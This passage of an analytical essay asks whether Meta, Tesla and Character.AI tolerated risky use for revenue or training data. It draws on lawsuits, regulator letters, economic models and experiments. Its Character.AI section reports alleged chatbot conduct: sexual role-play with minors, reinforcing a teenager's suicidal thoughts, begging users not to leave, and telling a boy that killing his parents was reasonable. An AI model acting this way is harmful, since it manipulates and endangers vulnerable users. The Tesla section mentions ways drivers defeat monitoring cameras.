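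Meta also tried to make scams appear less common. Its Ad Library lets anyone search the ads on its platforms, and Japanese regulators were using it to check for fraud. Staff listed the search terms that people in Japan used most, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They aimed to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that ads deleted from the library also disappear from the platforms, so users see fewer scams. That is true of the deleted ads, but deleting the scams that common searches find makes the library a worse measure of the scams that remain.

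The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, followed by Santa Clara County, California, in May 2026 and Rhode Island, the first state to sue, in October. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that the state wants Meta to pay penalties, provide restitution to consumers and surrender its profits from the ads. Meta called the suit "unfounded". Much of the case repeats what Reuters published, so it adds little independent evidence until the court can compel Meta to produce documents.

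Private plaintiffs have done badly so far. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that in another case, now before an appeals court, Meta argues that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Neither the ruling nor Meta's argument depends on whether the company tolerated fraud for money.

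The largest financial threat to Meta comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or to take effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms it, it could fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum is more than $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in penalties that Meta had expected.

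### Why an advertising platform may moderate less

Meta's documents concern one company and one kind of abuse. Economists have also asked whether selling ads gives platforms in general a reason to tolerate harmful content. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) compares a platform that sells ads with one that charges users a fee.

In their model, each user has a level of extremeness x between 0 and 1, with equal numbers of users at every level. A user gains αx from posting, because people with extreme opinions care more about expressing them. Reading is worth v, less the annoyance caused by every post more extreme than the reader's own. The platform removes all posts above a cut-off y, and the people who would have written them leave. A user who remains gets

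U(x) = αx + v − ½(y² − x²)

and joins only if this is at least zero. An advertising platform earns the same amount from every user, so it wants as many as possible. A subscription platform wants the largest product of its fee and its number of subscribers.

Suppose α is 0.2 and v is 0.32. If the platform removes nothing, the mildest 43% of people find it too unpleasant and stay away, so its audience is 57%. With a cut-off of 0.8, it loses the most extreme fifth but everyone else uses it, so its audience rises to 80%. Any stricter rule would drive away users without attracting new ones, so an advertising platform chooses 0.8. A subscription platform would lower the cut-off to about 0.46, because people will pay more for a cleaner feed. The users' combined benefit is greatest at about 0.67. This matches Liu and colleagues' general result that, among platforms that moderate at all, advertising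 platforms are less strict than would be best for society and subscription platforms are stricter.

Liu and colleagues also find that a subscription platform always gains from a better filter, but an advertising platform may not. An imperfect filter lets some extreme posts through, so some of the people who write them stay and count towards the audience that the platform sells to advertisers. A perfect filter would drive them out. When executives blame weak enforcement on poor technology, the firm may therefore have chosen to keep the technology poor. In the earlier model of enforcement, the firm would then partly decide k itself.

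In a 2022 document, Meta staff noted a "lack of investment" in automated detection of scams, which the company then classed as a "low severity" problem. In 2023, Meta restricted its safety teams' use of computing power because virtual reality and AI needed so much. The restriction suggests competing priorities as much as a wish for weak filters. Stone said that Meta had since greatly expanded the number of staff working on scam ads.

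The model also omits the money that fraudulent advertisers pay the platform directly, which strengthens the platform's incentive to tolerate them. Extreme users in the model are valuable only as an audience.

Advertisers can also push a platform to moderate harmful content. Liu and colleagues contrast their work with a model by Madio and Quinn, in which harmful content attracts more users overall but repels advertisers, so the platform moderates to keep the advertisers. Meta seems to have faced some of this pressure. In 2022 it told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Pressure from advertisers therefore helped mainly where the fraud also hurt them, and the effect did not last. By early 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their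 brands.

### Experiments that removed harmful content

Experiments can show whether a platform loses money by removing harmful content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* without needing the platforms' cooperation, by recruiting people who agreed to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, while the others saw everything. Jiménez-Durán, writing in ProMarket (2025), reports that there were 742 participants and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. In an early draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported that 6.6% of the content users saw was toxic, according to the software's classification.

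People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. Their own posts were also less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious and that what holds their attention is not necessarily good for them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping users engaged.

The design is strong because the extension removed toxic posts and left the rest of the feed unchanged. But it changed the feeds of only a few hundred people on networks with hundreds of millions of users. If a platform cleaned up everyone's feed, people who had left because of harassment might return, an effect that no experiment on isolated users can detect. Insults also differ from scams, because an angry argument can hold a reader's attention, while a fake investment offer earns the platform money mostly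 because the fraudster pays to show it.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment covering 8 million users in India of a platform similar to TikTok. For a randomly chosen group, the platform replaced the personalised feed with random posts. Over a month, these users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, mainly hateful content about minorities, but spent 35% less time on the platform. A loss that large would deter most companies, but it is weak evidence about toxic content in particular, because random delivery also removed the cooking videos and cricket clips that users liked. The paper's averages suggest that toxic posts became slightly more frequent per hour of use. The control group saw an average of 19 in almost seven hours, or about 2.7 an hour, while the treated group saw 14 in about four and a half hours, or 3.1 an hour. Treated users also shared a larger proportion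 of the toxic posts they saw, so some of them were apparently looking for such posts.

More recent experiments have produced results more favourable to moderation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test new ranking algorithms that could add, remove or reorder posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. It reports less political polarisation without a loss of engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to accept an altered feed. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on the social network Bluesky. A chronological feed and a feed designed to mix in less extreme posts both showed people less contentious material than a feed that promotes the posts with the most reactions,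 and users still had a positive experience.

These results may not contradict the earlier ones, because hiding a post leaves the user with less to read, whereas a new ranking puts something else in its place. A platform with good material to show instead could lose little by removing harmful posts, and much of the trade-off would come from how it moderates. But the Bluesky study measured whether people enjoyed the feed, and a platform funded by advertising would also want to know how many ads they saw.

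### Was data part of the motive?

Meta does use data from risky advertising. According to its documents, a user who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them, because Meta's ad personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest. When Horwitz, reporting for Reuters, bought test ads that promised a weekly return of 10%, Meta's AI tool offered him ten new versions, one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and proposed to run them all and put his money into whichever did best. Each click would have helped the system learn how to make the scam more persuasive. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, alleges that Meta knowingly used its data on account holders to help advertisers reach vulnerable people.

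Meta therefore passes half of the first test for a data motive. It uses the records, but the stories contain no estimate of how much the records improve the product. A click on a fake investment offer may reveal little about which honest ads the same person would like. The documents instead give precise figures for the income from the ads themselves.

There is much better evidence that Meta had discretion. The China team is one example. Another is that Meta considered verifying the identity of every advertiser. Staff believed that it could do this in any country in less than six weeks and that it would reduce fraud. They put the cost at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of revenue, which would be nearly $8 billion on 2024 figures. In 2025 Meta planned to announce that it would verify everyone, but it postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Reuters could not learn why.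 Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

The documents that Reuters describes do not show that Meta tolerated scam ads to collect data. Meta's staff cited lost revenue as their reason for not going further, and nobody objected to a safeguard because it would reduce the supply of data. Meta also tells its investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue". A company that could learn nothing from clicks on scam ads would have had the same reasons to require 95% certainty, limit the cost of enforcement and let the China team go.

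### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could adopt any of Meta's rules to protect data instead of revenue, and doing so would be strong evidence of a data motive. If managers told a safety team that its filters must not remove more than 0.15% of the conversations available for training, the limit would work like Meta's revenue guardrail. A rule that let users accumulate more strikes if their conversations were especially useful would resemble the protection of "High Value Accounts". Investigators who obtain an AI company's internal documents should look for such limits and exceptions, because they show what the company was unwilling to lose even when nobody has written down a motive.

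Liu and colleagues' argument is less useful for chatbots. In their model, a subscription platform removes extreme posts because other subscribers would have to read them. Chatbot users do not normally see each other's conversations, so a fraudster's requests do not make the product worse for other subscribers. A subscription fee is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to expect strict enforcement from a chatbot company.

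The experiments on toxic content have a related limitation. Longer sessions produce more ad views and more records, so a fall in time spent reduces both a company's revenue and its data. For a social network, it makes sense to measure the loss mainly in advertising revenue. For a chatbot without ads, a long conversation may bring in no extra money, so its value would have to come from the data or the user's loyalty.

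Loyalty and growth seem to have mattered at Meta, which also makes chatbots. According to two people familiar with the meetings, Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Current and former employees told Reuters that Meta's permissive chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on engagement, but they did not mention training data.

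At other companies, the comparison between consumer and business accounts could be more informative if it took into account how customers pay. A consumer with a flat monthly subscription pays the same for five fraudulent messages as for five thousand, and each message uses some of the developer's computing power. Business customers who pay by volume are more like Meta's advertisers, since every additional request brings in money, but developers seldom train on their data. A developer that tolerates abuse for revenue should therefore be most lenient with customers who pay by volume, while one that wants data should be most lenient with consumers. A developer might also be lenient with consumers because it wants to grow, so the comparison could rule out a revenue motive more easily than it could prove a data motive.

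## Tesla: driver monitoring and the data from supervised driving

Usage data matters far more to Tesla than it did to Meta, for which clicks on scam ads were worth little compared with the money the advertisers paid. Tesla is trying to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one, and it learns from its customers' cars. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. A driver who reads a phone or falls asleep breaks Tesla's rules and endangers other people, but the car can still record the trip.

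### How a supervised drive becomes training data

Suppose a car running FSD fails to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, so the driver brakes. The car's cameras film the scene, and its computer logs the software's planned path and the moment the driver took over. If Tesla receives the clip, a data labeller can mark the pedestrian and the crossing. Engineers can then use the clip to train the next version of the software to brake in such scenes, or keep it as a test.

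Reuters described Tesla's video labelling in May 2026 after interviewing nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Hundreds of people in a Utah office watch video from cars running FSD, annotate good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. A team in Palo Alto reviewed near misses with pedestrians, and one source said colleagues called it the "trauma team".

Tesla has far more driving to learn from than people can watch. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, quotes a company post saying that Tesla's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is nearly 7 million hours of driving a day, with or without FSD. The Utah office had about 300 workers in mid-2025, who could watch perhaps 2,400 hours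 of video in a working day, or about one hour of every 2,900 driven. Tesla therefore needs signals that identify the moments worth watching. A takeover is a good signal because it marks a moment when a person thought the software was wrong. Tesla also uses takeovers to measure progress, and two large screens in the Utah office showed how far cars were driving between takeovers.

### A safeguard that Tesla can change by software

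Tesla began using the camera above the rear-view mirror to monitor drivers in May 2021, according to Teslarati. Sensors in the steering wheel already checked for the driver's hands, but drivers could buy devices that defeated the sensors. A driver who looks away for too long now gets a visual warning and then an audible one. Drivers who ignore the warnings can lose the use of FSD for that trip, and repeated offences lead to a suspension. Tesla sets the camera's sensitivity, the warnings and the penalties in software, so it can change all of them in cars it has already sold.

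Tesla has both loosened and tightened its driver monitoring. On New Year's Eve 2022, a Twitter user proposed that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on Full Self-Driving (FSD) should be able to turn off the "steering nag", the reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. Chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan". The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, looked into the exchange. Later in 2023, NHTSA discovered a setting that let Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways, run for long distances without such reminders. InsideEVs' *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* reports that the regulator ordered Tesla to explain the setting.

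Tesla tightened driver monitoring most clearly at the end of 2023. After an investigation into Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles, it recalled its cars and installed software to better detect inattentive drivers. In 2024 it softened a different alert, which tells FSD drivers that the cameras cannot see well, by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. Tesla may tighten monitoring further. *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD* (Jadhav, 2026) reports code that could stop FSD from starting when the cabin camera does not recognise an approved driver.

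Drivers can still defeat the camera. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* mentions owners who wear sunglasses or cover the camera with a folded banknote. But the camera does detect some inattention. According to the Model Y manual, if it detects a handheld device while Autopilot is on, the screen shows a message reminding the driver to pay attention. If the driver keeps holding the device and the car drives on, the trip counts as a tolerated session.

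### Project Rodeo

The most direct evidence that Tesla tolerates risk to get training data concerns its own employees. In 2024 Business Insider interviewed nine test drivers and three engineers for a report on Project Rodeo, a Tesla group that tests FSD on public roads. According to The Drive, the group's "golden manual" team follows traffic rules and drives without assistance, while its "critical intervention" team lets the software drive and takes over only to prevent a collision.

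Three members of the critical-intervention team and five other drivers familiar with it confirmed this instruction. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver*, drivers let cars roll through red lights, swerve into other lanes and break speed limits because supervisors encouraged them not to take over. One driver recalled that the car lunged at a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror before the driver could stop. The driver said the response at work was "That was perfect." None of the nine drivers reported being in a crash.

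Tesla's engineers explained that the longer the car drives itself, the more data they have. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the software makes 100 mistakes and would recover from 90 of them unaided. If a cautious driver takes over all 100 times, the engineers never learn which ten would have ended in a crash. If the driver waits until the last moment and takes over only ten times, they can tell the serious mistakes from the harmless ones and see how the software recovers.

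Other people bear part of the risk. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Consumer Reports that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers do not know they are near a test vehicle and have not consented to the danger. He was talking about Tesla owners who try out new features, but his point applies at least as well to drivers ordered to wait. Electrek notes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reportedly does similar tests with dummies on closed sites. Tesla could have collected some of this data without involving the public, though dummies do not react as a frightened cyclist would.

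Project Rodeo shows that Tesla has accepted danger on public roads in exchange for data, but not that it tolerates rule-breaking by customers, since the project's drivers were following instructions. Their work is closer to red teaming, and it might reduce Tesla's need for data from careless customers. An attentive paid driver can let the software continue a mistake and still brake in time, which a customer looking at a phone may fail to do.

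### What Tesla tells its customers

Tesla's software update 2025.32.3 includes a message suggesting that customers switch on FSD when the car detects that they are drowsy or have repeatedly drifted out of lane. One version reads "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". A hacker known as Green found the message in the update's code, and CleanTechnica (2025) reproduced a description of the change.

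Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about the feature and asked for a reply by 30 September 2025. She objected that the feature promotes FSD to people who may be unable to supervise it, and asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals, which tell FSD drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. She also cited an August 2025 statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and a promise of fewer "nags".

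In November Musk went further, telling shareholders that Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text and drive, "because that's really what people want to do". He said the car was still "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road", but that Tesla would allow texting within a month or two if the safety statistics supported it. In December a driver asked on X whether the latest version already allowed texting, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). As of May 2026, Tesla had not officially allowed it.

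In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each one implies more automation than the system has. In one, Musk recommends a video with the words "Make your espresso on the road while your Tesla drives itself". The driver in the video makes and drinks the coffee, leans the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach and says, "I think I can even take a nap". Two years earlier, NHTSA had complained about similar posts, including one about a man who used FSD to reach a hospital during a heart attack (ABC News, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*).

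The complaints do not seem to have changed Musk's habits. In September 2026 he shared a video of a 98-year-old who admits not watching the road (Lambert, 2026, *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*). In November he promoted FSD as a way for older people to travel more safely. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, observes that the drivers who need such help most may be the least able to supervise it.

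Two of the former labellers told Reuters of clips in which drivers took over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Two others remembered cars nearly hitting children. Reuters did not see the videos, and the accounts don't establish whether the drivers had been looking away or had trusted the car for too long. They suggest that records of dangerous drives reach the people who train the software. In the published interviews, no one claims that managers kept driver monitoring weak to get more of these records.

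### The case for letting drivers look away

Tesla defends looser monitoring by pointing out that people text at the wheel whether or not the law allows it. Musk has argued that a strict monitor can make this more dangerous, because some drivers switch the system off to text and then have no help. The same reasoning could justify the drowsiness message, since a tired driver who sees it is already driving and may well be safer with FSD steering.

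That could be true of every driver who would text or doze anyway, but the policy also affects drivers who would otherwise have paid attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers crash 10 times per million miles when texting without FSD, 4 times when texting with FSD, and once when watching the road with FSD. Each million miles of texting that moves from ordinary driving to FSD prevents six crashes, and each million miles in which an attentive FSD driver starts to text adds three. Allowing texting then reduces crashes only if it adds less than twice as many miles of new texting as it moves from ordinary driving to FSD.

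The alternatives a car could suggest to a drowsy driver, such as pulling over, also matter. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi accepts that a car might reasonably suggest driver assistance to an alert driver who briefly drifts out of lane. He sees a fundamentally different question when the car has just judged the driver to be drowsy, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). His letter followed an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026.

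Tesla also warns drivers on its website, in its manuals and in the fine print of its advertisements that they must actively supervise the system. These warnings help Tesla in court. The company has often cited them when sued over serious accidents, although they did not prevent a $243 million verdict over a fatal crash in Florida, which Tesla has appealed. In the economic model, a warning that shifts blame to the driver lowers p, the amount that Tesla expects to pay for the harm. A company that relies on warnings may therefore have less reason to enforce them.

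### The dispute over the crash statistics

Musk said that whether drivers may text depends on the safety statistics, so the quality of those statistics matters. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said a car on FSD was ten times safer. The company revised its method that November and now claims that cars on FSD travel about seven times as far between major crashes as the average US driver.

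Tesla estimates the American average by dividing all miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one was towed. For its own cars, it counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. Many cars need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the national figure includes crashes that Tesla leaves out of its own. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the original calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both figures, and Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three. The newer figure has the same flaw. Dividing it by the same factor would leave an advantage of a little over two times, but this is a rough estimate because the newer figure excludes Autopilot.

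Even the corrected number is based on comparing cars that are 4.1 years old on average with a national fleet that averages 12.8 years, and newer cars from almost every manufacturer have features such as automatic emergency braking. Two senators raise further problems in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment needed to report it.

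Tesla concedes that its estimate of the national average has limitations, but considers the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable" because of how Teslas running FSD compare with Teslas that people drive themselves. This comparison is much better than the one with the national average, because the cars are similar in age and equipment and Tesla records their crashes in the same way. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and research shows that they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Tesla reports highways and other roads separately, which helps, though a quiet suburban street and a busy junction still fall into the same category. The five-second rule could also distort the comparison. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes control ten seconds before the impact, the crash would presumably count against manual driving.

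Even if Tesla's figures were right, they would describe FSD used by drivers whom the car warns when they look away, and Tesla wants to use them to decide whether the warnings can stop. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Rogelberg that the earlier safety assessments no longer apply once drivers are allowed to text. Tesla would need to compare similar drivers under strict and lenient monitoring to find out what happens when people stop watching the road.

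Tesla's critics also have incomplete figures. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. NHTSA does not make companies report how many miles their systems drive, so a record month may reflect more use, more danger or both. The system is also not to blame for every crash in which it had been running. In one fatal case, federal investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Outsiders can rarely determine the cause, because Tesla routinely redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential.

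### The federal investigations

The most advanced investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2024, examines whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras and whether it warns the driver in time. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). The analysis covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Electrek, Tesla has conceded that its software fix would have prevented only three of the nine.

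A second investigation began in October 2025, after NHTSA received 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Other investigations concern Tesla's crash reporting and whether the 2023 Autopilot recall solved the problem of inattentive drivers. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 cars because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

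Driver monitoring has become part of the visibility investigation. Drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had become too hard for the software, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable while FSD is on, and every form of misuse it considered when designing the system. If the investigation leads to a recall, Tesla will probably have to change its visibility warnings. It is much less certain that Tesla would also have to monitor drivers more strictly.

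### Whether inattentive driving yields useful data

Tesla would have a data motive for tolerating inattention only if inattentive driving gave it something that attentive driving does not, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. The number of corrections Tesla receives is the distance driven with FSD, multiplied by the rate of mistakes and by the share of mistakes that drivers correct. Laxer monitoring may increase the distance, because people use the system more when it does not repeatedly prompt them to pay attention, but it lowers the share of mistakes they correct.

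For example, suppose customers drive a million miles, the software makes one mistake every 1,000 miles and attentive drivers correct 90% of them.

| | Strict monitoring | Lax monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with FSD | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Mistakes by the software | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share corrected | 90% | 60% |
| Corrections | 900 | 720 |
| Mistakes that nobody corrects | 100 | 480 |
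| Miles between corrections | 1,111 | 1,667 |

In this example, driving rises by a fifth, but Tesla gets a fifth fewer corrections. Driving would have to rise by half to keep the number of corrections the same. Nearly five times as many mistakes go uncorrected, and some of them end in crashes. The last row might mislead Tesla itself, because the distance between corrections rises by 50%, which looks like progress although the software has not changed.

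A lack of driver intervention is also ambiguous. If the car rolls through a stop sign while its driver reads a message, the record contains no correction, the same as if the car had stopped properly. Training that treats uninterrupted driving as good driving would then reinforce the mistake, much as the fraudster's thumbs-up would reinforce a phishing message. A labeller could spot the mistake, but only if the clip was selected for review for some reason other than a driver correction.

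Inattentive driving has some value as data because it produces long stretches in which the software has to get out of difficulty by itself, which is what Project Rodeo's engineers wanted. A driverless car will have nobody to correct it, so Tesla has to learn how FSD copes alone. More driving also brings more rare events, and a collision or sudden braking can mark these without the driver's help. But Tesla can also get rare events from attentive customers, and it can get the long stretches from professional testers who are ready to brake. Independent testers quoted by Quartz warned that FSD's most critical errors are split-second events that even professionals have to concentrate to catch. A distracted customer is likely to miss these errors, and Tesla then has no correction to record.

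A company that cared only about data would probably want its customers to use FSD as much as possible and to watch it closely. It would loosen the monitoring only if the warnings reduced FSD use so much that it lost more useful data from the missing miles than it would lose from less attentive drivers making fewer corrections. Tesla may know from its own records how strict the monitoring can be before that happens.

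### Sales, convenience or data

Tesla clearly uses data from supervised driving, including near misses, so it passes the first part of the data test. The value of that data is less clear. One former labeller said that the distance between takeovers went "up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Before Tesla launched its driverless taxis in Austin, staff filmed the area and labelled those videos, which suggests that ordinary customers' clips were not enough. Former employees said that new labelling projects often began with a news report or a social media post about a mistake. If Tesla had more useful footage than its staff could label, footage from one more distracted driver would have added very little.

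There is strong evidence that Tesla can choose how strictly it monitors drivers. It has made its monitoring stricter and its alerts gentler through software alone, and the 2023 recall shows that it could do more when a regulator insisted. Nobody outside the company knows how much even stricter monitoring would reduce subscriptions, miles driven or data collected.

The evidence that Tesla tolerated risk to get data is more direct for Project Rodeo than for customers. Project Rodeo engineers said that late intervention produces more data, and drivers described instructions to intervene late. There is no such statement about customers. Tesla had other reasons to relax the rules for customers, which its executives have discussed openly. Those reasons weaken the inference that a company willing to take risks with its employees for data would do the same with its customers.

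Musk called texting the "killer app" because people want to do it. The finance chief said the safety claim would drive sales and compared a $99-a-month subscription to a personal chauffeur. One of the targets in Musk's pay package, which could be worth $1 trillion, is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, which would bring in nearly $12 billion a year at that price. FSD is worth much less to drivers if they have to watch it, so Tesla would have a strong reason to relax its monitoring even if its cars recorded no data.

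Comparing owners who share their video with Tesla to owners who don't could provide better evidence. If Tesla monitored those who don't share more strictly, convenience and sales would not easily explain the difference. Internal documents could be even more informative. NHTSA's July letter asks Tesla to describe each version of its strategy for keeping drivers engaged in poor visibility, explain why it made each change, and hand over the related internal communications. The answers were due on 12 August 2026, though Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential.

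## Character.AI: conversations with minors as a business asset

Tesla probably learns more from attentive drivers than from distracted ones, which weakens any motive to let them look away for the sake of data. For a company that offers companionship, however, the long, intimate chats that can harm a lonely teenager are also the kind that developers find hardest to simulate. Character.AI has offered such chats since September 2022. Its users talk to "characters", chatbots that play celebrities, cartoon figures, therapists or people the users have invented. The app is free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription adds features such as faster replies and a longer memory.

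Until November 2025, Character.AI let teenagers hold open-ended chats, so a teenager's chat did not in itself break the company's rules. A chat became risky use when it endangered the child, for example when the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play or responded to talk of suicide by continuing the story.

### How the chats fed the model

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and trained their own language model from scratch. In March 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. Wang (2023) explained the firm's reasons in *Investing in Character.AI*. She expected the biggest winners in AI to include companies with a "magical data feedback loop", and wrote that Character.AI already had one because billions of interactions were going back into its model.

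Wang did not describe the training. In one simple version, the company would record which replies kept people talking and train the model to write similar ones. If a 15-year-old stayed up until 3 a.m. because a character begged her not to leave, the begging would count as a success. As with the fraudster's thumbs-up, the model would learn to repeat such examples unless someone found and removed them.

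According to Wang, the average user spent two hours a day on the platform. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company gives figures of more than 20 million monthly users and 2 billion minutes of chat a month, which works out to about 100 minutes per user per month, or a little over three minutes a day. Wang was promoting an investment and may have counted only days when people used the site. If both sets of figures are roughly right, most people chat briefly and a much smaller group does most of the chatting.

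Shazeer also spoke of the app as a way to advance AI. In an August 2023 interview he said the app looked like entertainment from the outside, but the company had picked a product whose success depended mainly on the quality of the AI. Earlier that year he had compared the work to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". These remarks could describe a company that tolerates odd or dangerous uses because it learns from them, or equally founders who enjoy launching things.

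### The Google deal weakens the loop

In August 2024 the founders told their staff about a $2.7 billion deal in which Google would license the company's models and hire both founders and several colleagues. Character.AI then stopped building its own models. In their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), two Texas families who sued that December cite press reports that the company had followed a "closed-loop strategy", running its chatbots on its own model and using the usage data for further training. After the deal, it adapted models that others had built, such as Meta's Llama.

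The chats could still help with that adaptation, for instance by teaching a borrowed model to stay in character. But they no longer shaped a model that only Character.AI owned, and any rival could start from the same version of Llama. In the economic model's notation, v fell in August 2024, but not to zero, since the company's training documentation still lists users' interactions as training data (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

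### The claim that data was the point

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first lawsuit over a death. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide, and she alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The Texas families sued on behalf of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. They allege that chatbots led the boy to harm himself and told him that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his time online.

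The Texas families also make the most direct accusation of a data motive in any of the cases so far. They allege that the founders and Google marketed the app to children to get their data, which was valuable and very hard to obtain elsewhere. They claim that even the most harmful conversations had economic value because they supplied training material. The families make some of these claims, including the one about harmful conversations, "on information and belief," which means they believe the claims but do not yet have direct evidence.

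The families argue mainly from the company's finances. The service cost about $30 million a month to run, and about 139,000 subscribers paid $10 a month each, which brought in $1.4 million, less than 5% of the cost. To break even, the company would have needed 3 million subscribers at that price, or a price of about $215 a month. It did not seem to be planning to rely on advertising either. The families infer that Google and the founders valued the business at $3 billion because of its users' intimate data. They point to the terms of service, which gave the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to "exploit, commercialize and otherwise use" what people wrote.

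The licence is good evidence that the company wanted to be free to use the chats, though such broad terms are common. Revenue is an unlikely reason for tolerating risky use, because a free user brings in no money and uses computing power, so r in the economic model is negative for most sessions. With 20 million users, the loss is about $1.43 per user per month. For data alone to justify that loss, a month of one user's chats would have to be worth at least that much to the company.

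But even if revenue is ruled out, growth remains a possible motive, as well as data. The Texas families themselves argue that the founders never expected subscriptions to make a profit and hoped to become more valuable to a big technology company that might buy them out. A teenager who chats for two hours a day adds to that value even if nobody trains a model on what she writes.

One of the families' own exhibits also raises doubts about how useful a harmful chat is as training data. A tester opened an account as a child who had turned 13 that day, and the app recommended a character called "CEO", which began sexual role-play. The tester wrote 80 words and the chatbot wrote 4,135. Because 98% of the text was the model's own output, training on it would add little information about how people talk. The chat could show which replies kept the child in the conversation, but that would be useful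 mainly for making the app harder to leave.

The families also cite Shazeer's remark that someone training to be a therapist would want a bot that acts suicidal. He was defending the range of things a chatbot should be able to say, and the remark does not show that he valued distressed teenagers as a source of data.

### Kentucky's case

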